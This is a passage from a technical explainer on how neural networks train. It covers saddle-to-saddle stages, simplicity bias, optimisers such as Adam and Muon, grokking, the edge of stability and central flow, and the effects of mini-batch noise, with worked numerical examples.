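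Learning in stages can also make a hard target learnable. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, defined the "leap" of a target function as the largest number of new input variables that the network must discover at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one variable to those already found, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. They conjectured that with d inputs, SGD takes time of roughly d² if the leap is at most 2, and d raised to the power of the leap if it is larger. They proved a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, the estimate is 10⁴ for the three-term sum and 10⁶ for the single product. The conjecture also fits the difficulty of parity, which has no simpler part to learn first.

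### Simple patterns first

Networks outside these idealised settings also tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, as Belrose, Pope and colleagues found in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They trained image classifiers on unaltered images and tested them throughout training on edited ones. In one test, they edited pictures of one class so that the average pixel values and the correlations between pixels matched those of another class. A person would usually still recognise the original object, but after about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited pictures to the new class, compared with 10% for random guessing. Later in training, the networks relied much less on these simple statistics.

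They found a similar order in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They generated nonsense text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words), and other text that also reproduced the frequencies of adjacent pairs. The models reached their lowest early loss on the single-token text first and then on the pair text, both between steps 64 and 256. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, after which it fell again, apparently because the models had learned to work out a text's statistics while reading it.

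This is good evidence for the order of learning, but it does not show that the networks passed saddles. Belrose and colleagues suggest instead that networks learn complex statistics later because these contribute much less to the loss of an untrained network. Researchers can also detect stages by measuring the degeneracy of the solution during training, which is covered in "Does SGD select good solutions, or do good solutions fill most of the space?"

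Learning simple patterns first is a problem if the network never learns the complex ones, which sometimes happens. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images perfectly using the digit alone. Replacing the photographs at random did not change their answers, even though a network trained on the photographs alone could reach 95.4% accuracy.

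The most likely explanation is that the digit already brings the loss close to zero, which leaves almost no gradient for learning about vehicles. But Shah and colleagues also found the bias when the simple feature was less accurate. Their data set had one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and many complex ones that each allowed 100%. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy on new data. When the simple feature was also present, networks relied only on it and reached about 95%, whatever learning rate, batch size or weight decay the researchers tried.

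Simplicity bias can thus cause the second and third kinds of sub-optimality from the first section. The X-ray network that relies on a corner marker would be an example, because a marker is much easier to detect than a disease. But Shah and colleagues deliberately made the gap between simple and complex features very large, so their results show how strong the bias can be rather than its usual strength.

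### Adam and Muon

Gradient descent learns strong components first because they have larger gradients. An optimiser that evens out the sizes of the gradients can therefore change the order. Adam evens them out for individual weights. Without its averaging over past steps, it would move every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared the two methods on a problem where one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. The best boundary between the classes is bent. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses only one of the two informative coordinates, while this stripped-down Adam learns a bent one that uses both. The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and fixed output weights. In experiments, full Adam also did better than SGD on six benchmarks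 with misleading simple features.

Adam does not remove simplicity bias altogether. Shah and colleagues found that networks trained with several different optimisers relied on the simplest feature. Belrose and colleagues also saw a simplicity bias, and they trained most of their image networks with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, goes further. It treats the update to each weight matrix as a whole and sets all the update's non-zero singular values to about 1, so weak components grow as fast as strong ones. In the two-component example, a and b then both grow at a constant rate, and u grows roughly as t². If that rate is 1, the component of strength 1 is now half learned first, after 0.68 time units, and the component of strength 3 after 1.19. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes this result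 for a simplified Muon and explains that training is faster because it no longer passes near the saddles.

Simplified Muon generalised worse than SGD in an experiment where a network had to translate four numbers into four output patterns. The network had seven input formats and seven output channels, but the training data covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Both optimisers fitted the training data perfectly. The network trained with SGD also got the other 35 combinations right, because it had found a shared representation of rank four. The network trained with simplified Muon had memorised the training combinations separately and failed on the rest.

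Muon sometimes does better than SGD, though. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel that gave away the answer to images of handwritten digits, then measured how well networks recognised the digits without it. Muon did better than SGD when the pixel was bright, but worse when it was faint. A bright pixel is a stronger feature than the digit's shape, so SGD learns the pixel first, while Muon learns both together. Simplicity bias therefore helps when the strongest pattern in the data is the one developers want the network to learn. These experiments used small networks, so they don't show how much the choice of optimiser changes what a large language model learns.

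### Large initial weights

Whether training progresses in stages also depends on the initial weights. Suppose each component of the two-component example starts at a = 10 and b = 0. For the product u = ab to grow from 0 to its target s of 3 or 1, b has to move only to about 0.3 or 0.1, and a hardly changes. The factor a² + b² stays close to 100, so the equation is approximately du/dt = 100(s − u). Both components are half learned at the same time, after about 0.007 time units, and neither has a plateau.

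In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network's output is almost a linear function of the changes in them, and with squared error the loss near the starting point is roughly bowl-shaped. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough for the hidden units to learn new features of the data. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is an extreme case of the rich regime in which the initial weights are very small.

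Multiplying a network's output by a constant can also switch the network between the regimes. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With a multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network uses. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved. Lazy networks can fit their training data, but they often need many more examples to do well on new data because they do not learn features. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is a nearly lazy process.

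The size of the initial weights only partly explains the stages. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights of low rank. The loss dropped immediately because training did not begin near a saddle, but plateaus followed. With ordinary random weights, the plateaus gradually shortened as the initial weights were made larger, and at intermediate sizes the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex.

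### Grokking

Some networks go through a late stage of training that barely shows in the training loss. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered it in small transformers trained to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97 (*Grokking*, 2022). A network trained on half of the table got almost every training example right within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. They named this delayed jump grokking. Weight decay was among the most effective ways to make networks generalise from less data.

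Weight decay can have this effect because many weight vectors fit the training data, and some are much smaller than others. Simon and colleagues explain that if the decay is extremely weak, training first fits the data and then shrinks the weights while keeping the fit. This shrinkage doesn't change the function in the two-weight network, but it can in a larger one. Storing many separate answers tends to take larger weights than computing them all with one rule, so the slow shrinkage favours the rule.

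In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied how a small transformer learned addition modulo 113. The network learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by combining rotations. This mechanism developed gradually while accuracy on new examples was still poor. That accuracy jumped late in training, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

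But grokking can also happen without weight decay. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues demonstrated this with a two-layer network in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). They proposed that the network first fits the training examples lazily, with features close to its random initial ones, and learns useful features only later. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved that such a delay can occur when the initial weights are large and weight decay is weak. Training can stay near a lazy solution for roughly (1/λ) ln α, where λ is the decay strength and α is the scale of the initial weights, and then move quickly to a solution with small weights.

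The best general account of grokking is probably a late change from lazy to rich learning, with weight decay as one common cause of the change. This account covers grokking with and without weight decay and explains why large initial weights lengthen the delay. Corlouer and colleagues still call it a hypothesis, and most of the detailed evidence comes from small networks on artificial tasks. On this account, the delay differs from a saddle-to-saddle plateau because the network already has low training loss and is moving slowly among solutions that fit the data.

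## How does the learning rate decide which minima can be reached?

In the two-weight network, training with very small steps leads to the minimum with the same value of a² − b² as the starting weights. With larger steps, training may be unable to settle there, because gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only at minima whose sharpness is below 2/η. The learning rate therefore controls which minima training can settle at, as well as how fast the weights move.

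### The 2/η limit

A loss with one weight x and constant curvature S can be written as L = ½Sx², with its minimum at x = 0. Its slope is Sx, so a step with learning rate η takes x to x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x. Every step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by the same factor, 1 − ηS.

If ηS is 0.5, the distance halves at each step. If ηS is 1.5, the factor is −0.5, so the weight jumps to the other side of the minimum but lands half as far away. At ηS = 2 the factor is −1, and the weight bounces between the same two points forever. At ηS = 2.1 it is −1.1, and after 20 steps the weight is almost seven times as far from the minimum as it started. The oscillations grow whenever S exceeds 2/η.

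With many weights and a quadratic loss, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue determines whether the whole run is stable. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. Gradient descent converges at η = 0.09, where the limit 2/η is 22.2. At η = 0.11 the limit falls to 18.2, which is below the curvature of the steep direction, so the weights diverge along that direction while still converging along the gentle one.

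Close to a minimum, a network's loss is usually well approximated by a quadratic. If the sharpness at the minimum is above 2/η, any small displacement along the sharpest direction grows, so in practice gradient descent cannot settle there. It would stay only if it landed exactly on the minimum, where the gradient is zero.

### Two runs from the same start

Suppose the two-weight network starts at (3, 0.1), where a² − b² is 8.99. With a very small learning rate, the weights reach about (3.02, 0.33). Since ab = 1 there, the sharpness a² + b² equals √((a² − b²)² + 4), which is about 9.21.

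With η = 0.3 the limit is 6.67, so this minimum is unstable. The first step takes b from 0.1 to 0.73 and the product ab from 0.3 to 2.2, past the target of 1. The weights then jump from side to side. The last column of the table gives the sharpness of the minimum the weights would reach if the learning rate became very small from that step on.

| Step | a | b | ab | Loss | Sharpness reached with tiny steps from here |
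|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.245 | 9.21 |
| 1 | 3.021 | 0.730 | 2.205 | 0.726 | 8.82 |
| 2 | 2.757 | −0.362 | −0.999 | 1.998 | 7.73 |
| 3 | 2.540 | 1.291 | 3.279 | 2.597 | 5.18 |
| 4 | 1.657 | −0.445 | −0.738 | 1.510 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 1.425 | 0.419 | 0.596 | 0.081 | 2.73 |
| 6 | 1.475 | 0.591 | 0.872 | 0.008 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 1.505 | 0.664 | 1.000 | below 0.001 | 2.71 |

The loss rises to more than ten times its starting value before it collapses. Meanwhile, the two weights become more equal, because each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². The error, ab − 1, is squared, so overshooting and undershooting both have this effect. By step 3, the minimum ahead is flat enough to be stable. From step 4 onwards, ab approaches 1 from below without crossing it again, and the run settles near (1.51, 0.66) with a sharpness of about 2.7. When the loss spikes and the weights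 then land in a flatter region, researchers call it a catapult.

The final sharpness is far below the limit of 6.67 because the jumps were already large when the run entered the stable region. The limit excludes minima that are too sharp, but it doesn't determine which of the others a run will reach, or whether it will reach any of them. With η = 1 and the same start, both weights exceed 1,000 at the third step and the run diverges.

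Here the learning rate changes the weights but not the function they compute. "Do flat minima generalise better?" covers whether larger networks do better on new data at flatter minima.

### The edge of stability

The run above started with a sharpness already over the limit. Larger networks usually start well below it, and their sharpness rises towards it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained many networks with full-batch gradient descent and measured the sharpness during training. As long as it was below 2/η, it almost always kept rising, apart from brief dips. They called this progressive sharpening.

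One experiment trained VGG, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With steps small enough to follow the continuous downhill path, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The learning rate would have to be under 0.0009 to keep the limit above that peak.

At ordinary learning rates, the sharpness reaches 2/η partway through training. When it reached the limit of 2/η = 200 in a small network trained with η = 0.01, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as the calculation for a quadratic predicts. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but the run did not diverge. In general, the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 2/η, while the loss fluctuated over short stretches but fell over long ones. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

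An experiment showed that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down. A network was trained with η = 2/200 until its sharpness settled around 200, and then the learning rate was cut to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300. A small enough learning rate avoids the edge altogether, but training then takes much longer. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

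Progressive sharpening has exceptions. With cross-entropy, the log-probability loss that classifiers and language models use, sharpness typically drops at the end of training, because the curvature of this loss becomes small once the network classifies the examples by a wide margin. Sharpening is also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

In the two-weight network, the sharpness rises because the weights must grow to fit the target, and the curvature grows with them. Along the small-step path from (0.5, 0.1), the sharpness increases from about 1.04 to 2.01. No comparable explanation exists for networks in general. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why progressive sharpening occurs, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues still called it theoretically unexplained in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). Several papers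 from 2025 and 2026 study it in minimal models, but the question does not seem to be settled. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (September 2026), Berthier described the reason deep networks have such sharp valleys as largely an open problem.

### Why training does not diverge

The quadratic calculation wrongly predicts that oscillations above the limit grow forever, because it treats the curvature as constant. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2023) explains what happens instead by including the cubic term of the loss's Taylor expansion.

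Suppose the weights oscillate around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, and are currently at w̄ + xu. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is ordinary descent. The second changes sign with x, so it moves the weights from one side to the other and roughly cancels over two steps. In the third term, ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so this term lowers the sharpness. It depends on x², which is positive on both sides, so its effects add up. Oscillation along the sharpest direction therefore reduces the sharpness, and large oscillations reduce it much faster than small ones.

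A loss with two variables is enough to show the whole cycle. The following is a simplified form of an example in Berthier's paper:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − εy

Here x is the position across a valley and y the position along it. The curvature across the valley floor is y, and the small constant ε tilts the floor so that going downhill means going into sharper territory. One step of gradient descent changes the variables as follows:

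x → (1 − ηy)x

y → y + η(ε − ½x²)

While x is close to zero, the sharpness y rises by ηε per step, which is progressive sharpening. Once y passes 2/η, x starts to oscillate with growing amplitude. When x² exceeds 2ε, y falls. After y drops below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and y begins to rise again. With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, y rises by 0.003 per step when x is near zero. It stays level on average if x² averages 0.02, which means x oscillates by about 0.14 to either side of zero.

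This feedback does not always lead to steady hovering. Berthier's full example adds two terms, −εx and ½ζx³, where ζ is an adjustable constant. He calculates that the swings in sharpness slowly die out if ζ² is greater than 2/9 and slowly grow if it is smaller.

### The path without the oscillations

In real networks, several Hessian eigenvalues often reach 2/η together. The weights then oscillate along several directions at once, and the exact path can be chaotic. Cohen and colleagues found that the average path is much simpler and derived an equation for it, which they call the central flow.

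For one oscillating direction, the derivation needs only the expansion above. The average of x is zero, so the second term disappears. If q is the average of x², the average path follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½q∇S)

In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η, so q must be just large enough to cancel progressive sharpening. Let p = −∇L·∇S be the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let c be the squared length of ∇S. Then q = 2p/c. In the valley example, p is ε and c is 1, so q is 2ε, as before. When the sharpness is below 2/η, or when ordinary descent would lower it, q is zero and the equation describes ordinary descent in very small steps.

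Equivalently, the central flow goes downhill but leaves out the part of each movement that would push the sharpness above 2/η. The learning rate therefore sets both the speed of the average path and the boundary of the region it must stay in. Raising the learning rate makes the path move faster and shrinks that region.

The central flow also explains why the loss falls unevenly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the flow. The actual weights sit on the walls of the valley rather than its floor, which adds about q/η to the average loss when one direction oscillates. This extra loss rises and falls with the oscillations while the loss on the valley floor keeps falling.

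The derivation of the flow is informal, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. The researchers tested six kinds of network, including transformers, on part of CIFAR-10 and on a task of sorting sequences. In general, the real weights stayed close to the central flow throughout long runs, much closer than they stayed to the path of ordinary small-step descent. The flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curves, with no constants fitted to the run. However, it was less accurate at high learning rates and in networks with max(0, x) units, and often less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error.

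All these experiments used small networks, because simulating the flow requires repeated estimates of the sharpest directions and of how their curvature changes. They also used full batches and no momentum. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether SGD has a comparable average path, since its randomness may prevent any single smooth curve from describing it.

Berthier derives the central flow more systematically. He assumes that the loss is a steep valley plus a gentle slope of size ε along its floor, and lets ε shrink. The weights bounce across the valley at every step, the swings in sharpness take on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. When they are this far apart, averaging over the fast motions gives the central flow. The argument is still not a proof, because it assumes that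 the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and Berthier notes that this fails in some artificial examples.

In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) criticises the central flow for imposing the limit on the sharpness as a constraint, which makes the flow hard to simulate and analyse. His alternative tracks the centre of the oscillations, their direction and their size x. The size changes at the rate (S − 2/η)x, so the oscillations grow when the sharpness S is above the limit 2/η and shrink when it is below. The hovering of the sharpness around the limit therefore follows from the equations. Edge Flow also reproduces the first overshoot of the sharpness and the accompanying loss spikes, which the central flow averages away. Simulating it takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent at the coarsest setting. A third model, the Rod Flow of Regis and Chewi (2026), treats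 two successive weight vectors as the ends of a moving rod, but according to Marion it misses self-stabilisation when a run first reaches the edge of stability. Berthier regards the central flow as the simplest and coarsest of these descriptions. Which model to use depends on whether one needs the long-run path or the individual spikes.

### What the learning rate does in RMSProp

RMSProp is Adam without momentum. It divides the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Cohen and colleagues first analysed a simpler version that uses one step size for all weights. In this version, oscillations make the gradients larger, which shrinks the steps until the run is stable. At the edge of stability, the actual step size averages 2/S, the largest step that is stable at the current sharpness S.

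The learning rate η chosen by the programmer does not appear in this formula. At the edge, η only affects how strongly the oscillations push the weights towards lower sharpness. Raising η often slows training at first but tends to speed it up later, because the weights reach flatter regions where the step size 2/S is larger. To test this, the researchers removed the push towards lower sharpness from the equations while keeping the step size at 2/S. The modified flow moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps there, and reduced the loss more slowly in the long run.

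Full RMSProp behaves similarly, but with a separate step size for each weight. The limit applies to the curvature after rescaling by those step sizes, so it does not constrain the ordinary sharpness. RMSProp computes only gradients, but its step sizes come to depend on the Hessian because its oscillations contain information about it.

### Mini-batches

In SGD, the sharpness of the full training loss usually levels off below 2/η, and it levels off even lower with smaller batches. One reason is that each step uses the loss of a single mini-batch, which can curve more strongly than the loss averaged over all the data.

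Suppose there are two training examples with losses ½·10x² and ½·10y². The average loss has curvature 5 in both directions, so full-batch gradient descent is stable as long as the learning rate η is below 0.4. With a batch size of one, each step multiplies either x or y by 1 − 10η and leaves the other unchanged, so SGD is stable only if η is below 0.2. This lower limit comes from the curvature of 10 along each example's own gradient, which is twice the sharpness of the average loss.

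Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a measure of this curvature, called batch sharpness:

batch sharpness = E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H_B are the gradient and the Hessian of the loss on a random mini-batch B, and E is the average over mini-batches. Batch sharpness is 10 in the example with two losses. The researchers trained image classifiers with many combinations of batch size and learning rate. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while the full-batch sharpness settled at a lower level.

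A value near 2/η is not enough to show that curvature is limiting the run, because SGD with a fixed learning rate jitters even where the loss curves gently. Andreyev and Beneventano show that a related ratio, which uses the full-batch Hessian, is close to 2/η whenever the weights oscillate for any reason. To tell the two cases apart, they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size during training. The change set off a catapult if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η, and otherwise only made the weights jitter more. They also prove that on a quadratic approximation of the loss, batch sharpness above 2/η makes the oscillations unstable. These results are good evidence that batch sharpness is the relevant quantity for plain SGD, though the experiments used fairly small image data sets.

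Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for how far the full-batch sharpness falls below 2/η. Mini-batch noise keeps adding to the oscillation along the sharpest direction. For the oscillation to stay the same size on average, the multiplication at each step must shrink it slightly, which requires a sharpness below 2/η. If τ² is the variance of the mini-batch gradient along that direction and q is again the average of x², the balance gives

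gap = ητ²/(2q) = ηcτ²/(4p)

(In their version, c leaves out the part of ∇S that points along the oscillation.) Since τ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, the gap should be too.

They tested this with η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. In a small fully connected network, the sharpness settled at about 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it was about 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50. In the fully connected network, the gap scaled as the batch size to the power −1.27, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.

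This is stronger evidence for the general trend than for the exact formula. The predicted size of the gap depends heavily on how one measures p, and the derivation treats p, c and the noise variance as constant once the sharpness has settled. The derivation also leaves out differences in curvature between mini-batches, which alone cause the lower limit in the example with two losses. Noise also causes a slow drift among minima, which is covered in "What does the randomness of mini-batches do?"

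Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, also changes the limit. In full-batch training it raises the limit to 2(1 + β)/η, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness rose to that level and stopped there. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that momentum lowered the level with small batches, where batch sharpness settled near 2(1 − β)/η. With η = 0.005 and β = 0.9, the level is 760 for large batches and 40 for small ones, compared with 400 for plain SGD.

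The low value for small batches comes from the way momentum accumulates gradients. Each mini-batch gradient contributes to the current step, β times as much to the next, β² times as much to the one after, and so on. Its total effect is that of a step with learning rate η/(1 − β), which is ten times η when β is 0.9. Putting this larger learning rate into the ordinary limit gives 2(1 − β)/η. In training on 8,000 images, batches of up to about 16 counted as small, and batch sharpness rose gradually between the two levels as the batches grew. According to Andreyev and colleagues, much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls in this intermediate range.

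They have no proof that batch sharpness itself sets the limit when there is momentum, so they treat it as an indicator. As with plain SGD, destabilising changes to the settings triggered catapults once batch sharpness had levelled off. They also matched the effective learning rates of two runs with batches of 4, using a learning rate of 0.001 with momentum 0.9 in one and 0.01 without momentum in the other. The full-batch sharpness settled at about the same level in both, but the weights followed different paths.

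## What does the randomness of mini-batches do?

With a fixed learning rate, mini-batch noise usually keeps the weights jittering around a minimum, which raises the loss a little. The noise can also slowly carry the weights from one minimum to another. Researchers disagree about whether that movement explains why SGD's solutions work well on new data.

### How far the weights spread

The one-weight loss from the previous section, now written ½hx² with curvature h, is enough to calculate the spread. If each slope also contains a random error with mean zero and variance σ², a step becomes

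x → (1 − ηh)x − η · error

If V is the variance of x over many runs, one step turns it into (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ². Descent shrinks the spread and noise adds to it. The two balance when

V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh))

For h = σ² = 1, the variance settles at about 0.053 when η = 0.1 and 0.005 when η = 0.01, so the weight is typically about 0.23 or 0.07 from the minimum, respectively. The lower learning rate brings the weight closer to the minimum but takes longer. The gap between the variance and its final value halves about every 3 steps at η = 0.1 and about every 34 steps at η = 0.01. This is one reason to start training with a high learning rate and lower it later.

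A batch of B examples divides the variance of the error by B. If ηh is small, the spread is approximately ησ²/(2Bh), which depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio η/B. The average extra loss, ½hV, is approximately ησ²/(4B) whatever the curvature. Similarly, when a warm fluid jostles a particle in a valley, the particle's average extra energy in each direction depends on the temperature and not on the valley's steepness. Researchers therefore treat η/B as a rough temperature. The analogy also suggests the common rule of thumb of doubling the learning rate when doubling the batch size.

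### The continuous model and its limits

Many theories of SGD replace its separate steps with a continuous random path, described by a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(ηC) dW

Here C is the covariance matrix of the mini-batch gradient, which gives the noise variance in every direction. dW stands for independent Gaussian noise, and one unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps. In the example with one weight, the SDE predicts a variance of ησ²/(2h), without the ηh that appears in the exact formula. At η = 0.1, the SDE gives 0.050 and the exact formula gives 0.053.

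The SDE approximation often works well. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) cites tests in which SDEs closely tracked the optimisers they approximate on several kinds of image network. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compared an SDE with the exact variance calculation in a simplified model and found that the two gave almost identical final losses.

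But the error grows as ηh approaches 2. At ηh = 1.9, the true variance is 20 times the predicted one. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the exact distribution for quadratic losses and warned about this discrepancy. The sharpness of real networks often rises towards the stability limit, so the SDE is least reliable along the sharpest directions. Some versions add correction terms in powers of ηh, but these also fail once ηh is around 1, according to *Stochastic learning flow* (2026). That paper tracks the mean and covariance of the weights without such an expansion, though its method fails when the weights' distribution is far from Gaussian.

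Mini-batches also differ in curvature. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) shows that if the curvature has mean h and variance Γ over mini-batches, the weights' spread around the minimum is finite only when ηΓ < h(2 − ηh). The SDE requires only that ηΓ < 2h. With η = 0.5, h = 1 and Γ = 3.5, the SDE predicts a stable spread, but under SGD the mean squared distance from the minimum eventually grows by 12.5% per step.

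Shuffling also violates the standard SDE's assumption that the noise is independent from one step to the next, because it draws examples without repeats. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) proposes a different random process for this case.

If the curvature is zero, nothing pulls the weight back. Its variance after n steps is nη²σ²/B and keeps growing, as in a random walk. Ignashin and colleagues found that the weights of vision and language networks stayed within a limited range along curved directions and wandered along nearly flat ones.

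### Noise depends on direction and position

Unlike a real temperature, mini-batch noise varies with direction. In the two-weight network with correct outputs 0.5 and 1.5, the two single-example gradients at any minimum are +0.5(b, a) and −0.5(b, a). Both point straight across the valley, so there is no noise along it. The noise variance is 0.25(a² + b²), which is 0.5 at (1, 1) and about 4 at (4, ¼). In this example, the noise covariance is exactly a quarter of the Hessian.

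Theorists often assume such a proportional relationship for networks in general. The usual argument for it requires the model's predicted probabilities to match the true ones. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that a trained classifier with finite weights doesn't meet this condition. They instead derive that the noise covariance is proportional to the average of the squared single-example Hessians.

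To test it, they compared noise variance with curvature along many directions within single fully connected layers. The variance grew in proportion to the curvature raised to a power between 1 and 2. The power was close to 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy. With a power of 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise variance. The spread of the weights is roughly proportional to noise variance divided by curvature, so it would be ten times larger in the sharper direction. If the noise were equal in all directions, the spread would be 100 times smaller in the sharper direction.

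With either loss, the Hessian of a single example has one dominant direction. The power is higher for cross-entropy because the examples with the strongest curvature also tend to align with the sharpest directions of the average loss, and squaring gives those examples extra weight. The powers were fitted within individual layers, so they differ between layers and may not hold for a whole network.

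### Where SGD would spend its time

With a fixed learning rate and enough time, noise can carry the weights over barriers between valleys. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) derives how often SGD would then visit each region. The result resembles the Boltzmann distribution of physics, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature, and the learning rate acts as the temperature. SGD spends almost all its time near critical points, and for every saddle or maximum there is some set of local minima that it visits exponentially more often.

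The energy in this result depends on the noise as well as the loss, so the favoured state need not be the global minimum. Suppose two valleys meet at a pass. The floor of one is 1.0 below the pass, and the noise variance there is 1. The floor of the other is only 0.8 below, but its noise variance is ½. The energy barrier to leaving a valley is twice the height of the pass above its floor, divided by the noise variance, which gives 2 for the deeper valley and 3.2 for the shallower one. SGD would therefore spend roughly e^(1.2/η) times as long in the shallower valley, or about 160,000 times as long at η = 0.1.

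Such a distribution takes a very long time to emerge. Leaving the deeper valley takes roughly e^(2/η) steps, or about 500 million at η = 0.1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ at η = 0.05. In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025), the same researchers proved that the time to reach the global minimum also grows exponentially with 1/η. The exponent depends on the hardest trap to escape that SGD may fall into on the way, even if it is not on the direct route. They tested this on a function of two variables with three minima, using 500 runs for each learning rate. The logarithm of the waiting time rose almost linearly with 1/η, at close to the predicted slope.

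Real training is much shorter. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues used 117,000 steps for a standard image-classification run and gradually lowered the learning rate to zero, which makes late escapes even rarer. The theory also assumes noise in every direction at every point, but with n training examples the noise can span at most n − 1 directions, often far fewer than the number of weights. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) also notes that the noise is missing from most directions in networks with far more weights than examples. If a network fits every example exactly, the noise disappears and SGD stops moving. The long-run distribution is therefore better evidence of which way noise pushes the weights than of where an actual run ends, unless the barriers are very low.

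### Drift along a set of minima

Noise can also move the weights between minima without lifting them over a barrier. In the two-weight network, a step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², where e is the error on the example used. Full-batch training uses the average error, which is zero on the curve of minima, so a² − b² stops changing there. With correct outputs 0.5 and 1.5 and a batch size of one, the error on the drawn example is usually about +0.5 or −0.5. Since e² is positive in both cases, the two weights keep becoming more equal.

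Starting from the minimum (2, ½), a² − b² halves in about 230 steps at η = 0.1 and about 27,000 steps at η = 0.01. By then the sharpness has fallen from 4.25 to about 2.74. The number of steps this drift takes grows roughly as 1/η², far more slowly than the exponential number needed to cross a barrier.

Larger networks can drift for the same reason. Jitter across a valley raises the loss more where the walls are steeper, so the loss averaged over the jitter slopes slightly down towards gentler walls. This slope is the ½x²∇S term from the self-stabilisation calculation, with random jitter in place of a regular oscillation.

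Most of the theory concerns label noise, which means adding a fresh random error to the correct answer at every step. Blanc and colleagues first described the drift for deep networks in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019). Their proof covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights barely move. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, followed the drift for longer. They proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a point where the gradient of the following sum is almost zero:

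L(w) + λR(w), with λ = ηs²/B

Here s² is the variance of the label noise. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a higher temperature biases SGD more strongly towards flat minima. At larger learning rates, R penalises high eigenvalues disproportionately. When an eigenvalue reaches 1.8/η, its penalty is about 2.6 times what the formula for small learning rates gives.

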